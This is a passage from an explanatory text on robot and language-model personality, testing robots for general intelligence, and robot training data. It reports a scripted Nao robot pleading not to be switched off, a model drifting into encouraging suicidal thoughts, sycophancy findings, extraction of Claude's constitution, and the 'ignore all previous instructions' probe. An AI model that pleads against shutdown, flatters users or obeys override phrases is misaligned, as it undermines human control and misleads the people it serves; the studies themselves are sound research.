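Suppose the use of "please" has a variance of 1 between models and 4 between the records of a single model. Differences between models then account for 1/5 of the total variance, or 0.2, which is above the required 0.1.

Seventy-nine features passed all three tests, and most of their variation fell into six groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3, for example, were among the most "planful" models, meaning they said what they would do next at almost every step. Language models therefore have personalities in a modest sense. However, the study treated each model as an individual, and thousands of robots may run on the same model.

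### Manner and decisions

A robot's voice, gaze, gestures and choice of words can display a personality that has no effect on how it carries out tasks. A robot with a timid voice and one with a hearty voice may both reach past a vase to get plates at the same speed, because the policy that moves the arm never receives the description of the personality. If the timid robot moves the vase out of the way first, its timidity affects its actions as well as its voice.

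A robot can strongly affect how people feel about it just by displaying a personality. In *Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens and colleagues, 2025), 63 people played a drawing game with a humanoid robot called NICO. In each of 12 rounds, the person had 30 seconds to draw an object while the robot tried to guess it. A language model, instructed to act as either an agreeable or a disagreeable art teacher, wrote the robot's remarks. After a wrong guess, the agreeable robot frowned, while the disagreeable one put its hands to its face and looked angry.

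The 30 people who met the agreeable robot gave it an average likeability rating of 3.8 out of 5, while the 33 who met the other robot gave it 2.48. They also felt safer with the agreeable robot, although both had identical bodies. They did not report significantly more motivation, and the robot guessed about the same number of drawings in both groups (6.6 and 6.39 out of 12).

The similar scores are unsurprising, since the same image-recognition network supplied the guesses for both characters. The robot's manner could affect the score only by changing how people drew. Participants who found the robot more agreeable scored higher, and Becker and colleagues suggest that a friendly robot may help some people. But higher scores could also have made the robot seem more agreeable, because it had fewer occasions to scowl when it recognised more drawings. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, too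 short to show whether people would tire of either character at home.

A personality that is obvious in small talk can be hard to see during a task. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) used written instructions to give language-model agents contrasting personalities. The differences were clearest in an icebreaking conversation and weaker in negotiation and survival exercises, where the goal largely determined what the agents said.

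### Written instructions

The easiest way to give a talking robot a character is to describe it in the *system prompt*, text that the maker puts before every conversation. The prompt has a large effect at first. In *Stable Personas* (2026), language models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. The assigned role explained about 92% of the variation in the models' self-descriptions and 90% of the variation in observers' ratings. The choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

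The effect of the instructions can fade as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed reason is that the instructions become a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. A 300-word description makes up three quarters of the text after 100 words of chat, but only 3% after 10,000. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long programming sessions, on a scale from 3 (fully in character as an assistant) to 0 (drifted). Average drift ranged from none to 0.83 points, depending on the model.

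A maker can also replace the description at any time, and the robot will then speak in a new character at its next conversation.

### Training on a description

Training builds the character into the model's weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them using *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document it published in January 2026 that sets out the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text to create training examples and to rank the model's responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

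Claude's constitution contains over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as many as the published system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Before the constitution was released, a user, Richard Weiss, got Opus 4.5 to reproduce the text, although it was not in the system prompt. If a robot ran on such a model, its trained character would remain even if its owner deleted every written instruction.

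Anthropic has not published its full method, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They described each of 11 characters, including a humorous one and a malicious one, in roughly ten first-person statements. A teacher model answered questions in character, and a smaller student model answered the same questions without the description. The student was then trained to be more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own. Finally, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on both.

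To test how firmly the models held their characters, Maiya and colleagues told them to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while those trained to have one were the most likely to stay in character. Further training can still overwrite such a character, and it may change unintentionally when a maker switches to a newer model.

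### Steering the model's activity

Engineers can also change a character while the model is running, without retraining it. *Persona vectors*, a method from 2025, uses the fact that a trait corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, engineers record the activity when the model shows a trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other:

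*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

Here *h* is a long list of numbers describing the activity at one layer of the network. Adding a multiple of *v* to *h* strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Engineers can also monitor how far the activity lies in the direction of *v*, to detect a change in character before it becomes obvious in conversation. Adding a large multiple of *v* has side effects. Maiya and colleagues found that steered models sometimes exaggerated a trait until they stopped making sense.

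In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activations that measures how closely the model keeps to its usual character as a helpful assistant. When they told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist, pushed it away from the assistant character and asked where it came from, its answer was that it was born in São Paulo.

Models also drifted in this direction without being pushed. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four topics. The models stayed in character when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted when the user was in emotional distress or asked about the model's own awareness. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The user's latest message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply, so a single question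 can matter more than the length of the conversation. A household robot that stays in character during chores could therefore drift when someone in distress asks it for advice.

Their remedy, *activation capping*, sets a floor under the model's position:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the assistant direction, with a length of 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the floor. With a floor of 5, the formula adds 2 to a position of 3 and leaves a position of 8 unchanged. Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play tricks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on ability tests, but it holds the character steady only while the maker keeps it switched on.

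### Whether a robot's description of itself predicts its conduct

Psychologists often measure human personality with questionnaires, and researchers have given the same ones to language models. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using one questionnaire with 300 statements and another with 44. The average correlation between scores on the two questionnaires was 0.90 for GPT-4o and close to zero for models with no training beyond pretraining.

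To get varied answers, the researchers had each model respond as 50 different people, such as someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts. GPT-4o's 0.90 therefore shows that a good model can play a character consistently across two questionnaires, as an actor could. It does not show that GPT-4o has a single stable personality.

Later studies compared models' answers with their behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as more agreeable but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy.

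Questionnaires designed for people might contain the wrong questions for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 new items about habits typical of these models, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but when 151 people rated what the models wrote, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' answers. The human ratings correlated much more strongly with those of AI judges, at 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

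Defenders of questionnaires can reply that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about specific behaviour, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a risky game. When the models did the task in the same conversation, the correlation between their answers and their behaviour averaged 0.40 across three of the four tasks, about as high as for people. In separate conversations, the correlation held mainly for behaviour that training had fixed, such as implicit bias, and collapsed for sycophancy. A robot that promises to be frank may therefore keep its promise during that conversation but still flatter its owner the next day.

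Records of ordinary work also suggest that a model's description of its own personality is an unreliable guide to its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a model's self-reported extraversion and how energetically it wrote. *AgentHabit* (2026), which covers 23 behaviours of 14 models in everyday tasks, found that self-reports only partly matched behaviour.

Self-descriptions may reveal more about training than about behaviour. For *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits. The closest fictional matches for the leading companies' models included Data, the precise and dutiful android in *Star Trek*. Those models also make up facts, which undermines the claim to precision.

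### One model in a thousand bodies

A woman who rents a robot may find it witty and a little cautious. If the maker has rented out a thousand units with the same model and system prompt, the other 999 probably are too. The personality is real, but the whole product line shares it, and her unit differs from the rest only in what it has stored about her household.

An update can also change the character while leaving that memory intact. Zhao and colleagues compared how much models wrote as though they were working alongside the reader, with words such as "we" and "please". They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two models that did this most, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among those that did it least. If the maker switched from one to the other, the robot would still have its memory of where the father's mug goes, but its manner would be different.

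In people, the body, memories and temperament stay together, so nobody normally has to decide which of them makes someone the same individual. A robot's maker can separate them. If the woman's robot breaks and the maker restores its notes to a new body with the same model, she will probably feel that she has her robot back. If the maker keeps the body and the notes but changes the model, she may feel that she has a different robot with her old robot's notes. These reactions suggest that a robot's personality depends on both its model and its notes, and hardly at all on which body it has.

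A maker could preserve much of a robot's character when replacing its model. Maiya and colleagues measured which traits three different models preferred to express, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three had trained on the same description of a loving character, the average correlation was 0.87. Such training preserves the character of the product line, but anything one robot had developed on its own would carry over only if its notes recorded it.

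A robot is an individual only if its own history changes how it decides, in a way that other units do not share. A note that it broke a glass by hurrying, which makes it slower near anything fragile, begins to look like a trait, whereas a note that blue mugs go on the low shelf is knowledge about a house. Cloos and colleagues' island agents offer some support for this, because they shared a model but kept separate notes and took up different pastimes. In most current robots the weights stay fixed after delivery, so notes are the main way for units to become different from one another.

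The robot's carefulness can be its own trait even if any unit with the same note would become just as careful. A perfect copy of a person would presumably share her temperament, and it would still be hers. Copying does mean that two robots can have the same personality. They become different individuals once they have different experiences, unless the maker merges their notes every night.

### A test over four weeks

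A fair test needs two units of the same model, with the same settings and software, in different homes. The robots spend the first two weeks settling in, so that their histories can diverge. In the third week, each household stages the same 20 small dilemmas, about three a day. In the fourth week, both households repeat them with new wording and different people.

Each dilemma needs two defensible answers. Almost any robot would warn someone about a fire, so that warning would reveal little about its personality. For example, the father asks the robot not to mention that he skipped his walk, and later his daughter asks how the day went. A week later, a guest breaks a cup and asks the robot to keep quiet. Other dilemmas could test whether it interrupts a phone call to report a slow leak, or corrects a visitor who has a date wrong. The households should watch what the robots do instead of asking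 what they would do, and start each dilemma in a new conversation so that an earlier promise doesn't affect the result.

The circumstances should also vary. *PTCBENCH* (2026) retests models after describing to them places such as a party or a workplace, and events such as a divorce. A household can stage some dilemmas among guests and others when the robot is alone with one person. At least one should follow a long, emotional conversation, because Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a character is most likely to slip then.

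Several people should record the robot's choices independently. Contreras's raters agreed only modestly about individual samples, and each model's score was based on a median of 37 ratings. A household cannot collect that many, but three or four observers are better than one. One of them should be a visitor, since a robot that has learned to please its owner may behave differently with a stranger.

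Suppose the first robot makes the same choice in both weeks in 17 of the 20 dilemmas. If it also matches the second robot in 16, the two share a character. If it matches the second robot in only 9, about as many as random choices would produce, something distinguishes them. If we treat the comparisons as independent, a gap as wide as that between 17 and 9 would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

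Finally, the maker swaps the two robots' notes, and the households repeat the dilemmas on which the robots disagreed.

| Result | Likely source of the character |
|---|---|
| A robot's choices change from week to week | It has no stable character, at least in these situations |
| Both robots are stable and choose alike | The model and instructions they share |
| Both are stable but differ, and the difference moves with the notes | Each robot's own history |
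| Both are stable but differ, and the difference stays with the body | Settings, hardware or weights that differ between the units |

If the maker updates the software during the test, the households have to start again. Repeating the test after a later update would show how much of the robot's personality remained.

### Personality and general intelligence

A robot doesn't need a distinctive personality to be generally intelligent. A thousand identical, bland robots would count as embodied AGI if each could learn any household job. Harnad's Total Turing Test is again the exception, because a robot without a stable character would eventually seem unlike a person and fail.

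Some traits do overlap with competence. Zhao and colleagues found that more planful models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.38. Newer models are also more planful, and they may succeed more often for other reasons, so planning aloud may not be the cause. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* that changing a model's Big Five traits affects its scores on ability tests. This could be simply because a model told to be careless works carelessly.

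Warmth and humour seem to matter much less. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4% on a test of general knowledge before Maiya and colleagues trained it, and 65.3% after they trained it to have the loving character, a difference within the margin of error. The malicious character scored 53.9%, but its description included an instruction to give misleading information.

But a machine's manner can affect how intelligent it seems. Before the drawing game, Becker and colleagues had 66 other people read a conversation with either the agreeable or the disagreeable character. On a scale where zero was neutral, readers rated the agreeable character's intelligence at 0.47 and the disagreeable one's at 0.25, although the same language model had written both. The disagreeable character was also less cooperative, which may have made it seem not to understand the task. No such difference was reported in the experiment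 with the physical robot.

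## What to do when meeting the robot face to face

In a study by Becker and colleagues, readers rated the same language model as more intelligent when it was agreeable. Someone who meets a robot in person also sees it move and may hear it plead, and experiments have measured how much each can mislead people.

### What first impressions are worth

Conversation is very weak evidence that a machine has a human mind. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges message a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research panel, who played 1,023 rounds of the test. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its rounds and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

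Both models had instructions to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With only minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. Adopting the persona therefore doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it more capable. Even ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%.

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, for example about the other party's day or job. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Judges did best when they said something strange to see the reaction, or tried a known trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. The equivalent for a robot is an odd physical request.

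A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), produced a similar result, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. They were right in 52% of the 33 games they decided, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 68%. The judges may have been slightly able to spot the machine, but not reliably.

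People often cannot tell from a robot's movements whether a person or a program is controlling it. *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) describes an experiment in which volunteers sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid, and played a button-pressing game. Sometimes another volunteer in a different room controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did, with reaction times that varied within the human range. After 100 rounds, the volunteers guessed which had been in control. *A new robotic twist on the "Turing test" fools human subjects* (Wells) reports that they were right half the time when it was the program and more often when it was a person. So they had some feel for human timing, but a little irregularity made the program hard to identify. If a robot hesitates before reaching for a cup,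 it may be thinking, or its program may simply vary the delay.

The effects of a robot's speech and movement are also hard to separate after a meeting. *A study of interactive robot architecture* asked people whether a person seemed to be operating a talking android, but their answers did not show whether its words or its body had created the impression. A tester can judge the two separately by having one colleague read a transcript of the meeting and another watch the film without sound.

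### A robot that asks to stay on

People tend to attribute human feelings and intentions to things that are not human, which psychologists call *anthropomorphism*. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, almost all students, each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid called Nao. Each person worked with Nao to plan a week, and the two played a question game. A voice over a loudspeaker then told the person that they could switch the robot off. In about half of the sessions, Nao begged them not to and said it was scared.

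Of the 43 people who heard the robot Nao plead to stay on, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who tried to switch it off waited an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. But Nao had no wish to stay on. An experimenter in another room was choosing its replies from a script.

Nao's manner, chatty or businesslike, made no significant difference to how many people left it on. After a plea, people hesitated longest with the businesslike robot, perhaps because its sudden show of fear did not fit their impression of it. Of the 13 people who left it on, some felt sorry for it, while others were curious or worried about doing something wrong, so not all of them believed Nao was afraid. Sympathy doesn't always change what people do. Horstmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which volunteers had to give a robot what they took to be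 electric shocks. They felt compassion for it, but all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in a similar experiment with a human victim.

A robot's movements can suggest a motive as strongly as a plea can. Fox reports that Figure disposed of most of its older Figure 02 robots by having them jump into a furnace of molten steel at a Finnish foundry. Figure had trained a model for the jump, using stunt performers' movements as a reference, in a nod to the end of *Terminator 2*. The company decided to scrap the robots and chose the method, though a viewer might see self-sacrifice in the footage.

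### The uncanny valley and Xpeng's Iron

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, but only up to a point. A robot that looks almost human, but has something slightly wrong with its skin or eyes, makes people uneasy. They warm to it again only if the likeness becomes nearly perfect. Mori called this dip the *uncanny valley* and thought that movement deepened it. Later experiments have had mixed results, partly because a robot can be humanlike in its face but not in its voice or gait. The uncanny valley describes how people feel about a robot, so a tester who finds one creepy has learned nothing about what it can do.

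A very humanlike robot can also make people doubt that it is a robot. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented its new Iron humanoid in Guangzhou on 5 November 2025. Iron crossed the stage so smoothly that people in the audience took it for a woman in a suit, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025). Within 24 hours, the company held a second demonstration, where an engineer cut open Iron's leg to reveal wires, motors and a metal frame before the robot walked off.

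Cutting into Iron showed that no person was inside, but not whether someone offstage was controlling it or whether it could do anything besides walk. It was reasonable to suspect a person inside, since Tesla had introduced its own humanoid project in 2021 with a dancer in a costume. Iron also looks human partly by design. It has a humanlike spine and flexible skin, as Abhishek (2025) notes in *XPENG’s Next-Gen IRON Humanoid Needed to Prove It Wasn’t Human*, but neither feature would help it learn a task such as loading a dishwasher.

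### Charming machines and clumsy ones

People often mistake a charming but narrow machine for a generally intelligent one. Tuesday Labs is planning a home robot called Voxel, with a former Pixar animator advising on its personality. According to *Media Monitor*, Voxel should be able to fetch objects, water plants and tell owners where it last saw their keys. Deliveries will not start before 2028, so nobody yet knows how it will behave at home. But an owner who enjoys its company may well assume that it can do much more than these tasks.

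The opposite error is to dismiss a capable mind because its hands are clumsy. People rarely make this mistake with each other. A family will still trust a man with a tremor to keep the accounts. The mistake is easier to make with robots, because a dropped cup is more visible than good planning. Hands and minds also improve at different rates. Vargas reports that by July 2026 1X's NEO had tendon-driven hands with touch sensing and force control but still lacked reliable autonomy. Another robot could have reliable autonomy but clumsy hands. It would not count as embodied AGI, but better hands might be all it needed.

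A tester can examine the robot's mind separately from its body by acting as its hands. She follows its instructions exactly while it watches through its cameras. The job should include a complication, such as blending soup when the blender's lid is missing, because any chatbot can recite the usual steps. If she gets the soup into the bowl without spilling any, the robot understood the job, even if it couldn't have done it with its own hands.

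### From ten minutes to a month

The procedure below has four stages, each longer and more expensive than the last. It starts with checks for a remote operator. The tester should write down the requests and scoring rules before the robot arrives.

| Stage | What to ask for | What a narrow robot would do | What a good result justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Five odd requests of different kinds | Talk sensibly about them, then offer a chore it knows | Spending an hour on it |
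| An hour in an unfamiliar home | Coffee, a chore shown once, and a job with a part missing | Make the coffee but fail to learn the chore | Saying that it can use its skills in a new place and learn at least one more |
| A day's work | Thirty or forty mixed jobs, with interruptions | Repeat a few jobs well and need rescuing from the rest | Using it for those jobs, with someone on call |
| A month together | New chores every week, changed rules, and some days with no requests | Perform the same on day 30 as on day 1 | A provisional verdict on general competence |

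In the first ten minutes, the woman who rented the robot could test it with five requests drawn from twenty she has written on slips of paper. She might ask it to put the heavier of two closed bags on a chair, or to turn a cereal box so that she can read the ingredients from where she is sitting. She could also ask it to prop the door open with something, put a scarf over the back of the sofa, or find out whether her father wants the window shut and act on his answer. A child could do all of these, and they require different abilities. A robot with a good language model but few other abilities will explain how to compare the bags but won't move either of them.

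She should give each request two marks, one for understanding it and one for carrying it out. The robot that explained how to compare the bags earns the first mark but not the second. With a single mark, she might let a good explanation make up for the robot's failure to move a bag. Failing all five requests is good evidence against general competence, but passing all five is only moderate evidence for it.

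The hour should take place in a home that the tester picks without telling the maker beforehand. The robot spends the first twenty minutes making coffee under the rules that Adams and colleagues drew up. The householder then shows it a chore she chooses, such as sorting the recycling by her council's rules, and watches it try. For the last twenty minutes, she gives it a job that cannot go to plan, such as switching on a lamp that has no bulb. Someone needs to stand by with the emergency stop throughout, because a falling humanoid can weigh as much as an adult. An hour allows too few attempts to measure reliability.

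A full day's work also tests how the robot holds up mechanically and how it handles interruptions. The doorbell may ring while it is making a bed, or someone may spill juice on the floor it has just cleaned. Figure 03 runs for five hours on a charge, according to Fox, so a full day would include at least one recharge, and the tester could see whether the robot went back to the half-made bed afterwards. At the end, she checks whether people spent more time preparing for the robot, rescuing it and redoing its work than they would have spent doing the jobs themselves.

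Long runs at one job are no substitute for this. In May 2026 Figure streamed a fleet of its humanoids sorting parcels for more than 80 hours without human intervention. Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026) points out that Figure had not disclosed the mix of parcels, how many were missorted, or how many robots were on the line at any moment. Even with those details, the run would have shown little beyond endurance at sorting parcels.

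The last stage is the only one long enough to test memory, goals and personality. People who live with a robot learn what it cannot do and stop asking for it, so its success rate can rise over the month even if it has learned nothing. To prevent this, a friend who never sees the robot should write each week's requests. If every new chore takes as long to teach as the first did, the robot is probably not building on what it already knows.

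The woman should also decide before the first day when she will switch the robot off, because if it pleads to stay on in week three, she will find that hard to ignore. She may choose to leave it on out of kindness, which has little downside, but she should not raise its score because of the plea. If the robot is doing something dangerous, she should switch it off whatever it says.

### How far a few successes should move her

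Suppose that a general robot succeeds at 90% of unrehearsed requests and a narrow one at 20%, and that before the meeting the chance that this robot is general is 1 in 1,000. All three numbers are illustrative. Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability on new evidence, then says

odds after = odds before × (0.9 / 0.2)<sup>*s*</sup> × (0.1 / 0.8)<sup>*f*</sup>

where *s* is the number of successes and *f* the number of failures. Each success multiplies the odds by 4.5, and each failure divides them by 8.

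The starting odds that the robot is generally intelligent are 1 to 999. Three successes multiply those odds by 4.5³, or about 91, which gives 91 to 999, a probability of about 8%. So a robot that has done three surprising things in a row is still very probably narrow. Five successes multiply the starting odds by about 1,845, which raises the probability to about 65%. If the robot then failed a sixth request, the probability would fall to about 19%.

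The result depends heavily on the starting figure. HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site, reports that makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, with theme parks, shops and public venues accounting for most of the third-quarter growth. If 1 in 1,000 of those robots had general intelligence, there would be about 38 in the world, and there is no published evidence of even one. A sceptic could reasonably start at 1 in 100,000. Five successes would then raise her estimate to only about 2%, and she would need nine to reach 88%.

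The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, which is often false. If all five involve picking up a small object and putting it somewhere, a narrow robot that manages the first will probably manage the others. Suppose its chance on each similar request is 60% after one success, while a general robot's stays at 90%. The first success still multiplies the odds by 4.5, but each of the next four multiplies them by only 1.5. Together, the five successes multiply the odds by about 23, which gives a probability of about 2% instead of 65%. The slips of paper should therefore call for different abilities.

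A hidden operator creates a worse kind of dependence, because one cause explains every success. Suppose the woman skips the checks and there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody is controlling the robot, with the same 90% success rate as a general robot. After five successes, the probability of an operator is about 87%, and that of a general robot about 9%. More successes would never raise the probability of a general robot above 1 in 11, because they are equally likely under both explanations. She would learn more from an hour spent ruling out an operator than from another hundred requests.

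### Figure 03 as an example

Figure 03, running Helix 2.5, is a good robot to try the procedure on because its maker has published unusually detailed results. The right-hand column of this table lists what the trial in 30 rented homes did not test.

| Stage | What is known | What the 30-home trial left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | An earlier Helix model walked to places that people named in ordinary speech | Odd requests from strangers |
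| An hour in an unfamiliar home | It completed 237 of 420 trials of three trained chores | A chore taught on the spot, and one policy doing all three chores |
| A day's work | Figure's robots have sorted parcels for days, and Figure 02 handled over 90,000 parts at a BMW factory | A day of mixed housework |
| A month together | Nothing from this trial | Memory for a household, learning over weeks, goals and personality |

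It is easy to read too much into the first row. Figure quotes "Go water the plants" as one of the spoken commands, but the result it reports is that the robot found its way through a cluttered home. Someone who heard the command and saw the robot reach the plants might well remember it watering them. Helix 2.5 may also handle unusual requests less well than its predecessor did. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, it was pretrained only on Figure's recordings of human activity, without the images and text used for Helix 02. Figure could make up for this by adding a separate planner.

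The second row is the strongest, and better than most makers can offer. But the 56% does not belong in the Bayesian calculation, which is about unrehearsed requests, because the robot had practised all three chores. A householder who asked for the towels and then the bed would also find out whether the robot can switch between each chore's version of the model by itself or needs an engineer to do it.

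On this evidence, Figure 03 is a narrow robot with a few household skills, which work a little more than half the time in homes it has never seen. The robot may have wider abilities that Figure has not shown, but the evidence gives no reason to assume so. Anyone who gets an hour with one would learn more by asking for something that isn't on Figure's list than by testing it with towels.

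## What limits the pace of progress

The shortage of training data is the limit on progress that roboticists discuss most. Figure pretrained the model that runs Figure 03 on recordings of a wide range of human activities, but the model still needed extra data for each of the three chores in the robot's home trial. The data shortage is also easing fastest, while hands, safety near people and running costs are improving more slowly.

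### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) compared the data available to chatbots and robots by converting both into time. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text and view the images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest reported teleoperated dataset held about one year of it. Many operators and robots took just under a year to collect that data. At the same pace, a robot dataset as large as a chatbot's would take 100,000 years to collect.

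Goldberg took the conversion from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A rough check is easy for text. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would read about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. Developers used about that much text to train a leading language model of the time.

Goldberg used the calculation to argue that engineers had to collect data differently, not to make a forecast. He expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually. The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a chatbot needs of reading, which nobody has shown. Children learn to handle cups within a few years, although evolution gave them a head start. Many robot models also start from a network already trained on web data.

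### Simulation and working robots

Simulated practice is cheap and works well for teaching robots to walk, fly and do backflips. Figure trained the balance layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation. Goldberg considers simulation unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on friction, slight bending and the exact points of contact. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

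Engineers have since found a use for simulation that avoids some of this problem. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model that can copy a task from one example in its input. The example can come from a simulator, even though the model never trained on simulated data. The simulation only has to show what to do, because the model has already learned about friction from real objects. The company demonstrated this for a subset of simple tasks.

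Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do commercial work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. That far exceeds the one year in his comparison, but all of the data comes from handling parcels. Ambi's machines combine learned models with older engineering methods that people can test part by part, and human operators help when a machine drops a parcel, which happens a few times an hour.

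How quickly robots can close the data gap depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids for the year. If 50,000 robots each recorded eight hours of varied work a day, they would produce about 16,700 years of data annually and close the gap in six years. But owners will not give robots that much varied work until the robots are good at it, so Goldberg suggests starting with one narrow job and expanding into similar ones.

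### Recordings of people

People already do varied work all day, and recording them requires no robot. Goldberg estimated that YouTube held 35,000 years of video but doubted its value for robots, because software cannot recover precise finger movements from a flat picture. Several groups have therefore made new recordings to train robots. *HumanNet* (2026) introduced a collection of one million hours, or 114 years.

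Figure pays members of the public to film themselves at work. *Introducing Index* reports 264,000 downloads of the company's app, 44,000 weekly users and $15 million in payments in the first four months. Users uploaded 30 minutes of video every second, and 华尔街见闻 reports that this had risen to about 35 minutes by September. The 30-minute figure is plausible because it would require each weekly user to record about seven hours a week.

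Thirty-five minutes is 2,100 seconds, so Index receives 2,100 seconds of experience every second, or 2,100 years every year. At that rate, 100,000 years of recordings would take

100,000 / 2,100 ≈ 48 years

If the rate doubled every year, the total after *n* years would be 2,100 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1), which passes 100,000 after about five and a half years. By then about 1.6 million people would have to be recording seven hours a week. Figure says it is on a path to a hundredfold increase. At that rate, reaching 100,000 would take less than six months.

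| Collection | Years of continuous recording | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's comparison | About 1 | Teleoperated robots |
| Ambi Robotics | 22 | Robots sorting parcels |
| *HumanNet* | 114 | Video of people |
| Index, at its September 2026 rate | 2,100 a year | Video of people at work, before filtering |
| YouTube, as Goldberg estimated it | 35,000 | Video of everything |
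| Training data of a vision-language model | 100,000 | Text and images |

These rows can't simply be added up. Figure discards uploads that are fraudulent, of poor quality or too similar to earlier ones, and it has not said how much remains. The variety of the data also matters. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* cites research by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who used more than 40,000 demonstrations. They found that robots kept improving as the places and objects became more varied, but that further demonstrations in the same setting eventually added little. Index does well on variety, with 373 different tasks and 116 different places in every 1,000 hours.

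### What more data buys

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more data, computation or parameters. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported one for robots in November 2025, based on 270,000 hours of recordings:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *L* is the model's error in predicting the next action, *D* is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α* are constants fitted for each kind of task. If *α* were 0.1, an invented value, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take roughly 1,000 times as much data. If *α* were 0.3, halving the error would take about ten times as much. A law of this form is encouraging because it lets a company plan, but progress can still be slow.

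The law also held only for sufficiently large models. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

Figure made a similar measurement for Index by training four models on increasing amounts of data, the largest eight times the smallest. Prediction error fell smoothly with each doubling. Figure used the smaller runs to predict the largest run's error and missed by only 0.54% of the total improvement. But the test covered just three doublings, and it measured prediction error rather than whether robots finished chores. The 30-home trial showed that pretraining on Index helps a great deal, but not how success rises as the dataset grows.

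Generalist AI has published more on success rates. Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, describes a model pretrained on half a million hours of recordings, about 57 years. The company gives comparisons for three tasks, each learned from about an hour of robot data:
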